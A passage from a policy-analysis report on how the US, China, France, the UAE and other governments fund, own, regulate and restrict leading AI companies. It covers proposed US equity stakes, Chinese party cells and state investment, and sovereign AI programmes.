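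Trump returned to the subject in an interview with TIME on 28 September, the day after he had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said no when asked about nationalising the leading AI companies. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He also claimed that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The discussion has not gone much further since.

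### Strategic supply or political insurance?

Jonathan Hillman, who runs CFR's tracker, finds that two conditions explain most of the government's stakes: the industry matters strategically, and private investors are not putting enough money into it. Intel and the mining companies broadly meet both. OpenAI meets only the first, because investors are eager to fund it. If it failed, the United States would still have several other leading AI companies. Hillman has called the proposed stake closer to political insurance than to industrial policy.

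Mallaby suspects a commercial motive. OpenAI is losing money and plans to sell shares to the public, and investors would take a government shareholding as a sign that Washington wants the company to succeed. Lutnick's calls on Intel's behalf show how valuable that support could be. Mallaby's co-host, Rebecca Patterson, thought OpenAI had plenty of access to capital. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

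A small stake would do little to achieve the stated aim of sharing wealth. Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, OpenAI's $42.6 billion would come to a one-time payment of about $125 each. Mallaby calculated that if the government took 5 per cent of the 12 biggest AI companies, including giants such as Apple, and gave it all to Americans under 18, each would get a little under $20,000. That would be useful but would not replace a career's earnings.

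Sanders's fund is much larger, but its income is uncertain. The senator's office calculates that a 5 per cent dividend on $7 trillion would pay every American about $1,000 a year. But AI companies mostly spend what they earn, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor not to expect normal dividends for a very long time. The government could sell shares instead, but selling a large part of the fund would lower the value of the rest. Even The Nation (2026), which favours public stakes, treats money as a fairly small part of the case for them, partly because AI may be a bubble.

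If raising money were the only aim, a tax would be simpler and would not give the government a reason to protect the companies it is supposed to regulate. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, so the government would gain by helping the company grow. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House for assurances that it would not bail out OpenAI or its competitors, and Quartz reports her concern that a financial stake would give the government a powerful incentive to rescue them.

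These motives are a problem for neoclassical realism, because the pressure for a stake seems to have come from inside the country. Domestic-politics theories, which Rose contrasted with neoclassical realism, explain such pressure more simply. But on 5 June Trump connected the stake to foreign competition. He said that Americans would "like it better" if they benefited from AI, and that the United States was leading China and wanted to keep it that way. On this reading, shares in AI companies are the kind of side payment that Onea expects leaders to use to win support for a strategy they have already chosen.

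Internal documents could show whether international pressure played a part. It did if officials discussed government stakes as a way to overcome resistance to data centres that they thought necessary to stay ahead of China, but not if they discussed only inequality and the next election. One offhand answer to reporters is weak evidence for either explanation.

### What voters, donors and lobbyists wanted

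Americans were wary of AI before the discussion began. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 50 per cent felt more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 10 per cent felt more excited than concerned. In the 2026 interview, TIME cited polling in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres. This opposition does not mean they want the government to own OpenAI, since someone can oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use and have no opinion about who should own the company.

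Hostility to AI mattered to Trump because much of it came from his own supporters. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, repeatedly attacked AI companies on his podcast for destroying jobs and concentrating power. The White House had rebuffed repeated attempts by Republican lawmakers to restrict AI over job losses and child safety. Government stakes offered Trump a way to respond to these voters without regulating the industry, which he said could put companies out of business.

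AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on politics, mostly to influence regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. It first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. Because OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing sides, Congress did not hear a single industry position on regulation.

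The industry was less divided about ownership. Executives at Microsoft and Meta responded coldly to the idea of a stake, and one AI lobbyist doubted that even the companies that had praised it would seriously push for it. Meta spent more than $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, so it is well placed to make its objections heard. David Sacks, who had also intervened over the June executive order, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

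Few others supported the proposal. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, was sceptical. Republican senators disliked the proposal but were not fond of the companies either. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called it a "head-scratcher". John Kennedy of Louisiana also had concerns about it, but said of AI executives, "I trust them like I trust the rest-stop bathroom."

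Public hostility put government ownership on the agenda but did not produce a coalition that could pass a law. This partly fits the prediction that low consent leads to later and weaker measures, but the test is imperfect because Trump never made a detailed proposal that companies or Congress could have weakened.

### Should there be one national AGI project?

None of these proposals would put the state in charge of building AGI, though some people have argued that it should be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that Washington would start some form of national AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that private companies can't protect their secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that a technology with such military power should be under the government's chain of command rather than left to a chief executive's judgement. A single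 project could also pool scarce chips and researchers, and American companies would no longer have a reason to cut corners on safety to beat one another.

A national project need not mean nationalisation. Aschenbrenner thought the companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The congressional commission that called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project also recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Despite the Manhattan Project comparison, such contracts would be a mix of buying and subsidy on the scale of state control.

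Critics object to a single US AI project for different reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that China would respond if the United States openly pursued a decisive advantage. China might sabotage the project, or the attempt might escalate into a wider conflict. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, worry more about power at home. A single project would remove the competing companies that now check one another, and whoever controlled it could gain enormous influence over the government. They think its effects on security and on the race with China could be good or bad.

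Staffing is also a practical problem. Johansen and Kruck found that the Pentagon could not compete with private employers for AI experts in the 2010s, and the best-paid researchers now earn far more than any federal salary.

The case for one project is strongest if AGI is close, because secrecy and speed would then matter most. It is weaker if progress is gradual, because several competing companies would probably find more useful applications, and the government could replace any supplier that performed poorly. Most of the disagreement therefore stems from different views of how soon AGI will arrive, and Trump's advisers were divided on this.

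### Railways and the atomic bomb

The United States has taken over whole industries before. In December 1917, eight months after entering the First World War, it took control of the railways because congestion was keeping supplies from the ports. President Wilson acted under a 1916 law, and Congress then guaranteed the owners payments based on their average earnings over three earlier years. The companies kept their property, and the government returned control to them in March 1920. Under Trump, by contrast, the government holds a stake in Intel but does not control the company.

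The Manhattan Project created a new capability. From 1942 the Army spent about $2 billion, roughly $30 billion to $40 billion in today's money, on laboratories and factories for which there was no commercial market. Private companies such as DuPont built and ran government-owned plants under contract. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over in January 1947 with a near-monopoly on bomb materials and the plants that made them. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954.

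AI companies are privately owned, as the railways were when Wilson took control of them, but they are worth far more than the Manhattan Project cost. OpenAI and Anthropic were together valued at about $1.8 trillion in mid-2026, and the government would have to pay for whatever it took. Taking control temporarily, as Wilson did, might cost less, but AI companies would be harder to run this way than railways because their researchers can resign and work for a competitor, possibly a foreign one.

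Secrecy would be harder too. The Army could hide a bomb programme partly because the programme had no customers, whereas AI companies sell to businesses and consumers around the world, and those sales help pay for new models. A government that wanted the secrecy of 1942 would have to take every advanced model off the market, as the June export controls did with two of Anthropic's, and then replace the lost revenue.

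## How does China direct AI companies that it mostly does not own?

Beijing directs AI companies mainly by controlling things they need, such as capital and permission to launch products, sell technology or travel abroad. It owns little of China's leading model developers and manages none of them. Its controls are effective at stopping companies but cannot supply the advanced chips those companies most lack.

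### Who owns the model developers

The Chinese state mostly does not own the AI companies it directs, although its AI policy has a reputation for being state-driven and top-down, with little room for agency, as Cheng and Lim (2025) note in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, uses corporate filings to trace the shareholders of the five leading independent developers in its report *Built and Owned* (2026).

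| Company | Who controls it | Share held by government bodies | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, with 81.6 per cent | 0.28 per cent | Private |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, with 51.8 per cent | 18.1 per cent | Private |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, with under a quarter of the shares but most of the votes | None reported | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2 per cent | 4.9 per cent, plus 3.5 per cent held by Tsinghua University | Listed in Hong Kong |
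| StepFun | Founder-led, with a new share register pending | Shanghai state funds hold stakes of unknown size | Private |

Except for MiniMax, the figures cover only the mainland business. Some of these companies also have a holding company abroad whose shareholders are not public.

Moonshot has the largest known government share, but the 18 government bodies behind it invested through funds and partnerships, and none is among the company's 13 direct shareholders. The largest holder is the national pension fund, with 7.4 per cent. These indirect investors can profit from Moonshot's success but have no obvious way of telling Yang what to build. Tencent, a private company with its own models, has invested in all five developers and is probably a more influential shareholder than most of the government bodies.

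### Party committees and golden shares

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation, or cell, wherever at least three members work, including in private companies. Kai von Carnap, a researcher at the University of Trier, says these cells check that the company follows regulations, give staff ideological instruction and monitor their loyalty to the party. Some also help the company obtain state capital, or influence executives' decisions. Private companies had 1.6 million cells in 2023, according to official figures, and experts think nearly every technology company has one.

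In April 2018 regulators closed Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke app owned by ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised, promised to strengthen party-building in the company and said it would hire thousands more content reviewers. Regulators forced these changes, so the case does not show that a party committee can force them by itself. Party members also do not usually run the AI companies. WireScreen counts seven party members among 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, and only one of the seven was a chief executive.

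The state also holds "golden shares" in some technology companies, as the American government does in U.S. Steel. The corporate-intelligence company Sayari says that stakes of 1 per cent in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent carry complete veto power and the right to place people in management. Sayari sells research on hidden state influence, so its claim about the veto needs checking against the terms of each deal. In 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. Golden shares give officials a say over what large platforms publish, but they matter less to a start-up that sells access to a model.

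The national AI fund is the only outside investor with voting shares in DeepSeek. Its 0.28 per cent stake alone does not let it outvote the founder, Liang Wenfeng, but it might have special rights that the parties have not published.

### State money

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026. Jiang (*How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026) describes how the first round left control with the founder, Liang. Commercial investors put their money into an entity that Liang holds, gave up their voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years unless the company listed earlier. The national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan, about $150 million, and was exempt from these terms.

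In October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion, from nearly 30 investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* first reported the round, and the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026) summarised the figures. State investors provided about 27 per cent, up from 2 per cent in June. The national fund again put in 1 billion yuan. Most of the increase came from state-owned businesses such as China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Private companies still led, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL investing 10 billion yuan each.

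The state's share of the October round is roughly $4.3 billion. This is better evidence of extractive capacity than the American Stargate project, where private companies pledged their own money. But state-owned companies also have commercial reasons to invest. Telecoms operators, for example, sell computing services and want good models to run on them. A larger state shareholding therefore gives Beijing more at stake in DeepSeek, but not necessarily more control over it.

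According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's 2017 AI plan set ministries, local governments and companies to work on the same goal, but Chinese and foreign venture capitalists provided much of the funding. Beijing is now limiting the foreign funding. Fortune (2026) reports that in late April 2026 the state planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without clearance.

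### Subsidised computing power

Chinese cities give AI companies "computing vouchers", which cover part or all of the cost of renting processors. In March 2025 Shenzhen gave more than 40 companies nearly 200 million yuan in vouchers for training models, with a maximum of 10 million yuan each. Shanghai offered to cover up to the full rental cost for some companies. Nye and Sun (2026) observe in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* that the eligible fields, including AI chips, robots and brain-computer interfaces, match the central government's priorities. The vouchers therefore give start-ups that want cheap computing power a reason to work in those fields.

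Nye and Sun call state control of computing power and other resources the material foundation of companies' obedience. That fits small companies better than leading ones, which depend on the state more for permission than for subsidies. By October 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in China, so Shenzhen's largest grant would have paid for roughly half of one. Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan of its own money to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

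### Registering models

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their services with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The rules require content to reflect "socialist core values". Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after receiving approval. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

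In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu sees these rules as a way to strengthen party control over information and make China technologically self-sufficient. The rules also give officials a reason to inspect companies. In September 2026 the regulator was checking DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspicions that they had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to the news site InternetUA.

Registration counts as a release control on the scale of state control, the level that Washington reached in June 2026 with its order to Anthropic. But the American order applied to one company for a short time, while the Chinese rules have applied to every public service for over three years. Companies plan for them, so officials rarely need to block a launch publicly.

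### Does military-civil fusion deliver?

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between its civilian economy and its armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. It includes joint laboratories, common technical standards and defence contracts that private companies can bid for. Private companies have gained access to military buyers, but there is little public evidence of how much they have improved the armed forces.

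The best evidence comes from procurement. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The top winners were state-owned defence groups and research institutes, but most of the organisations that won at least two contracts were newer suppliers without declared state ownership. This suggests the policy has widened the military's choice of suppliers. But award notices don't show whether the products worked, and the most secret contracts are probably missing from the data.

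In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, as WireScreen notes. The listing is weaker evidence because it reflects what American officials believe and does not show that either company's models have made Chinese forces more capable.

DeepSeek's technology has reached the defence industry. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model, according to a Reuters investigation. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so Norinco did not need the company's cooperation. Open release may therefore have done more than military-civil fusion to give Chinese engineers access to good AI, although it gives China no exclusive advantage because foreign armies can use the same models.

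In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials tended to mistake the aims of military-civil fusion for its results. The procurement data has since weakened that argument, but no public test shows whether China's approach produces better military AI than the Pentagon's contracts do.

### Intelligence law

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The government could use it to compel an AI developer to hand over user data or a model, which would put China at the level of compulsion on the scale. There is no well-documented public case of the government using the law on an AI developer, but this is weak evidence of restraint because such requests would be secret.

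The law matters partly because a Chinese company has no independent court in which to challenge an order and would take a large political risk by refusing in public. Executives know this, so the government may get what it wants without invoking the law. By contrast, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, sued the US government and won in one of two courts.

### From punishing founders to courting them

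Beijing's current approach follows a campaign that frightened private technology companies. In November 2020, days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech, the government halted the stock market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for making merchants sell only on its platform. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York that June, and regulators began a data investigation within days. They fined Didi 8 billion yuan in July 2022 and accused it of pretending to comply while working against them.

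The campaign ended gradually. In January 2023 a senior central bank official said that the clean-up of 14 large platforms' financial businesses was basically complete. By 2025 the government was courting private founders. Liang attended a forum with the premier, Li Qiang, in January. In February Xi hosted private entrepreneurs, promised that policies supporting them would not change, and told them to "unify thinking and action" with the party. Alibaba announced its 380 billion yuan plan a week later. In April the legislature passed a law to promote the private economy.

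Nye and Sun argue that companies now practise "proactive alignment", changing their plans to suit the state before anyone orders them to. They call DeepSeek and Zhipu "policy-native" because both fitted official priorities from early on. DeepSeek used money from Liang's hedge fund instead of foreign venture capital, and gave the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon early access to its V4 model. Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips.

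Both companies also had ordinary business reasons for these decisions. The United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so Huawei chips were among its few legal options. The hedge fund's money freed Liang from outside investors, which would also have appealed to a founder who wanted independence from everyone, including the state. DeepSeek published its models openly before the government's 2026 work report endorsed open-source AI communities, so the company may have anticipated the policy, or the government may have adopted what was already working. Alignment is a plausible explanation for why Beijing issues few public orders, but these cases don't show that companies gave up profit to please officials.

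### What 2026 added

In 2026 Beijing still tried to win over AI founders while making it harder for them, their staff and their technology to leave China. InternetUA, citing Bloomberg, reports that since the start of the year the government has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September officials began telling some executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips.

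In April, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that Chinese founders had moved abroad, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had left China had broken export laws, and in June they issued new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

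On 15 September, State Council rules took effect that let officials bar citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), says that only actual cases will show outsiders how broadly Beijing interprets the rules.

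Over the summer the commerce ministry also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased and open ones. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said officials had raised treating leaks of AI technology as offences under the national security law. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), published by FDD, an American think tank that favours a hard line on China, compares the possible access limits to the export controls that Washington had just placed on Anthropic.

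The draft the ministry published on 16 October was milder. It would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, which let other software call a model. Technology that companies have already published would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The ministry took comments until 15 November but required companies to register certain transfers immediately.

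On 22 October a social media account tied to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The ministry described the proposed export controls as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues instead that Beijing is leaving the models available for now while making clear that it can cut them off.

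The shift from the summer talks to the October draft fits the prediction that company resistance delays and weakens a measure. Companies with foreign customers attended the talks, and the draft protected much of their business abroad. But the ministry has its own reasons to want Chinese models in wide use, and the stricter ideas are known only from unnamed sources who said nothing was settled. No published record shows that companies changed the ministry's mind.

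### Why Beijing changed course

Economic need best explains why the campaign ended. In 2022 China's economy grew by only 3 per cent, according to official figures, and property companies were defaulting on their debts. The government needed private companies to invest and hire again. The January 2023 statement about the platforms came two years before DeepSeek became famous and Donald Trump returned to office, so neither can explain it. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but easing pressure on payment and shopping platforms would have done little to solve that problem.

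American pressure explains which founders Beijing favoured better than it explains the original campaign against technology companies. A government cut off from the best chips has good reason to honour people who can build strong models with fewer of them. The Jamestown Foundation describes open models as part of China's answer to the shortage, because developers around the world improve Chinese software for free, which makes up for some of the missing hardware. But Washington had already blacklisted Huawei and threatened to ban TikTok by late 2020, and a government concerned only with this rivalry would hardly have weakened several of its largest technology companies. Beijing may have wanted to move money and engineers from consumer apps into chips and other strategic industries, but the official charges against Alibaba and Didi concerned monopoly and data.

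Party cells, golden shares and content rules survived both the campaign and the thaw because the leadership worries about its own security. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, reprinted in The Star (2026), compares AI to the internet, which the party once feared and then brought under control by censoring it and supervising the companies. The article also reports that in January 2026 Xi called AI a revolution on the scale of the steam engine but warned officials not to let it "spiral out of control". In Schweller's terms, a leadership that feels vulnerable will want to supervise a powerful industry even when it also needs that industry to grow.

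The controls of 2026 reflect Beijing's security concerns about what American companies could buy or build as much as about American chip restrictions. Beijing tightened its rules on travel and foreign deals through the spring and summer, even though Washington eased some of the chip restrictions before the May summit. The Manus sale had shown that a rich American company could buy Chinese talent. Two of the sources for the Reuters report also said that officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests.

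### What Beijing cannot extract

Control over companies does not give China more chips. DeepSeek doubled the size of its October round partly because the price of an eight-chip Nvidia server had risen in four months from 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. So some of the money that state investors put into the company will cover higher prices instead of buying more computing power.

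Officials can press companies to use domestic chips, but they can't make those chips work as well as Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei processors. The company ran into persistent technical problems, went back to Nvidia chips for training and delayed the model. Zhipu did train GLM-5 on Huawei hardware, but practitioners quoted in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* still put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the leading ones.

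Local governments make it harder to use computing power well. Each wants its own AI companies and data centres, because officials gain from growth in their area. *Techno-Federalism* describes how companies use this local protectionism and the differences between local rules to advance their interests. A company that dislikes one city's conditions can seek a better offer elsewhere. The competition has helped create a large industry, but it also leads cities to duplicate each other's projects. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese outlets, that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing capacity was unused. Much of it was in the wrong place or unsuited to customers' needs. Xi's question that summer about whether every province should invest in AI suggests that the central government saw the problem but had not been able to prevent it.

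The incentives that make companies obedient can add to waste. Nye and Sun cite official theorists who warn against misallocating capital to win policy favour. If every company announces that it is working on the same priority, planners can't easily tell which ones have a useful product.

Companies also want foreign customers, which gives them a reason to resist being confined to the Chinese market. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, found that developers had built over 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, the largest family of derived models on the hosting site Hugging Face. This popularity gives China influence over the tools others use, but it also limits Beijing's control because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against security.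 In a speech at a Shanghai conference in July, Xi said that countries should encourage open source and that AI should remain secure and controllable. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that summer that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing open models.

The most important limit on Beijing's control is Chinese companies' reliance on foreign computing power. According to Asia Society, they still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips in data centres that foreign partners run. Beijing can tell Liang's engineers not to travel, but it has no authority over the machines they rent abroad. Washington claimed that authority with its November rule on renting out advanced American chips. If American officials enforce the rule, they will control a resource that China's party committees and state shareholders cannot replace.

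## What do governments do when the leading AI companies are foreign?

Most governments without a leading AI company buy American chips and models while also paying for some capability of their own and negotiating with Washington over access. They differ in how much they spend, whether they back a national company and how closely they tie themselves to the United States. The danger of depending on others became much clearer in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two most advanced models. European governments responded by pooling money and computing power, but there is little sign that policies in Europe, the Gulf and Asia are becoming alike.

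### The risk of losing access

American and Chinese leaders mainly fear that the other country will pull ahead. French and Indian leaders, whose countries are already far behind, have more reason to fear that a foreign government will withdraw the AI that their hospitals, banks and security agencies use. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's defence against hackers, and that the state where a developer operates can revoke that access within days, even from allies. Attackers can still use downloadable models or ordinary commercial accounts, so a country that loses access could face attackers whose tools are nearly as good as the ones it lost.

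Few countries can escape this risk. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power and produced all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models, according to an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. A state at the centre of a network that others rely on can cut them off from it, as the United States has done with international payments. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this power "weaponized interdependence".

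The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) cites the smaller case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been under American sanctions since 2025 and has lost access to digital services from American companies.

The different pressure also changes what governments can mobilise. Washington can seek resources from OpenAI, but no government outside the United States and China has a comparable company within its reach. Other governments can still draw money, land, electricity and data from their own societies and award public contracts. Their extractive capacity therefore affects how much they can spend on AI, but even those with a great deal of it cannot order a frontier model from a domestic supplier.

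### Build, buy, ally or regulate

Nearly every government lacks the means to build a frontier model. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the Epoch AI research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, and single runs could cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 advanced processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity.

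Matching an older model quickly becomes cheaper, however, because better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, a developer needs only about an eighth as much, so a determined government can always build an older model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most states focus instead on inference, which means running models that someone else has trained. They estimate that running downloadable or licensed models for its government and critical infrastructure would cost a country tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

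Buying AI services from abroad is cheaper still, but the supplier's government can interrupt them. Even projects that officials call "sovereign" often depend on foreign companies. About 70 per cent of the projects in the Center for a New American Security's index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The French AI and Digital Council warns that hosting American services in France would not stop Washington from switching them off, though it might help France negotiate.

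A government can also ally with the United States and accept its conditions, or pool resources with countries in the same position. Britain, Japan, South Korea and India belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI.

Regulation gives a government some influence over foreign companies that want to sell in its market. The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for selling AI to about 450 million people. But a law can't make a company offer its best model. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new family of models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty.

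Downloadable models can partly reduce a government's dependence on foreign AI companies, though many of the best are Chinese. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that they appeal partly because no country can suddenly ban their use. This is true only of models that a government has already downloaded. China could withhold the next generation, and by July 2026 American companies were lobbying against a possible US restriction on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of the models and enough computing power to run them.

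### Five responses

The table compares five countries that depend on foreign frontier models and American chip designs. The last column gives the domestic filter that best fits each government's choice.

| Country | Main programme | Money and computing power | National company | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | AI spending under the France 2030 investment plan, and support for Mistral | €655 million extra in June 2026; Mistral plans 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 | Mistral, a private company with a state bank among its shareholders | Strategic culture |
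| Britain | AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025) | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit; a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030 | None | Strategic culture |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE data centre and Falcon models | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024; 5-gigawatt campus planned | G42, whose chairman is the national security adviser | Extractive capacity |
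| India | IndiaAI Mission (2024) | About $1.25 billion over five years; some 38,000 processors to share by late 2025 | Sarvam, a start-up with government support | Leader images |
| South Korea | Government contest to build a national model (from August 2025) | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget | Several contestants, including LG and SK Telecom | State-society relations |

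The sums are not strictly comparable because the Emirati figure includes foreign investments by state-backed funds, while the French one is a single addition to existing spending. Japan and the UAE together account for more than two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, according to the Center for a New American Security. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan as building a selective fallback while staying in global supply chains.

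### The United Arab Emirates and France

The UAE and France each have a well-known family of downloadable models and depend on Nvidia's chips, but the UAE's leaders can commit their country's wealth far more easily. The UAE's ruling families control its oil revenue and sovereign wealth funds, and its Federal National Council can only advise. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, is national security adviser and chairs both G42 and the state-backed AI investment company MGX. A handful of people can therefore make decisions for the state, MGX and G42.

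French leaders have to get their budgets past a parliament in which no party has a majority. The constitution lets a government adopt a budget without a vote, but parliament can then bring the government down with a no-confidence motion, as it did to Michel Barnier's in December 2024. They also have a large deficit to reduce. Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026) reports that the €655 million announced in June will support infrastructure, computing power, research and companies. The much larger total of €109 billion that Emmanuel Macron announced in 2025 came mainly from private and foreign investors. The UAE promised €30 billion to €50 billion of it for an AI campus in France. That May, the Emirati investment company MGX joined Mistral, Nvidia and the French state bank Bpifrance in a venture to build a campus near Paris. France's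 elected government could not raise enough money at home, so it relied partly on the extractive capacity of the UAE, a monarchy.

The French state has several links to Mistral but no evident control over it. The public investment bank Bpifrance was already a shareholder when the Dutch company ASML led a €1.7 billion funding round, according to the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts, which described Mistral as independent. Bpifrance was also one of seven banks that lent Mistral $830 million for a data centre near Paris, according to SiliconANGLE's *LLM developer Mistral AI raises $830M in debt financing* (2026). The armed forces ministry is a customer under framework agreements, according to the Dutch technology site IO+. France is therefore a part-owner on the scale of state control, and it also buys from Mistral and subsidises it.

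The UAE is harder to place because the scale is designed for countries where company and government are separate. The UAE's national security adviser chairs the company, so the state has little need for a veto share or a legal order.

The two programmes also differ in size. CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* puts the capacity of Mistral's Paris site at 44 megawatts. Mistral aims to have 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *French start-up Mistral raises $830m for data centre in Paris* (2026). The Emirati framework with the United States is for 5,000 megawatts, though much of that is still only planned, and American companies will use much of the capacity.

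Extractive capacity explains the scale and speed of the Emirati programme well, but not why the UAE moved closer to the United States while France sought more distance. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. For its new campus, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. A government with so much money could have bought more independence if its main aim had been to avoid relying on Washington.

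The UAE's international position offers a simpler reason. The country lies across the Gulf from Iran and relies on American forces for protection, whereas France has its own nuclear weapons and allies in the EU. The two countries therefore differ mainly, but not only, on one filter. The comparison supports the prediction that governments with little capacity stay at levels of control that need a company's agreement, but it is weaker evidence about which foreign partner a government will choose.

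### France and Britain

France and Britain are a closer match in most respects. They have similar populations and incomes, elected governments, nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, but their strategic cultures differ. After American pressure forced both countries to abandon an invasion of Egypt in the Suez crisis of 1956, British governments decided to stay close to Washington, while France developed its own nuclear force and in 1966 left NATO's integrated military command.

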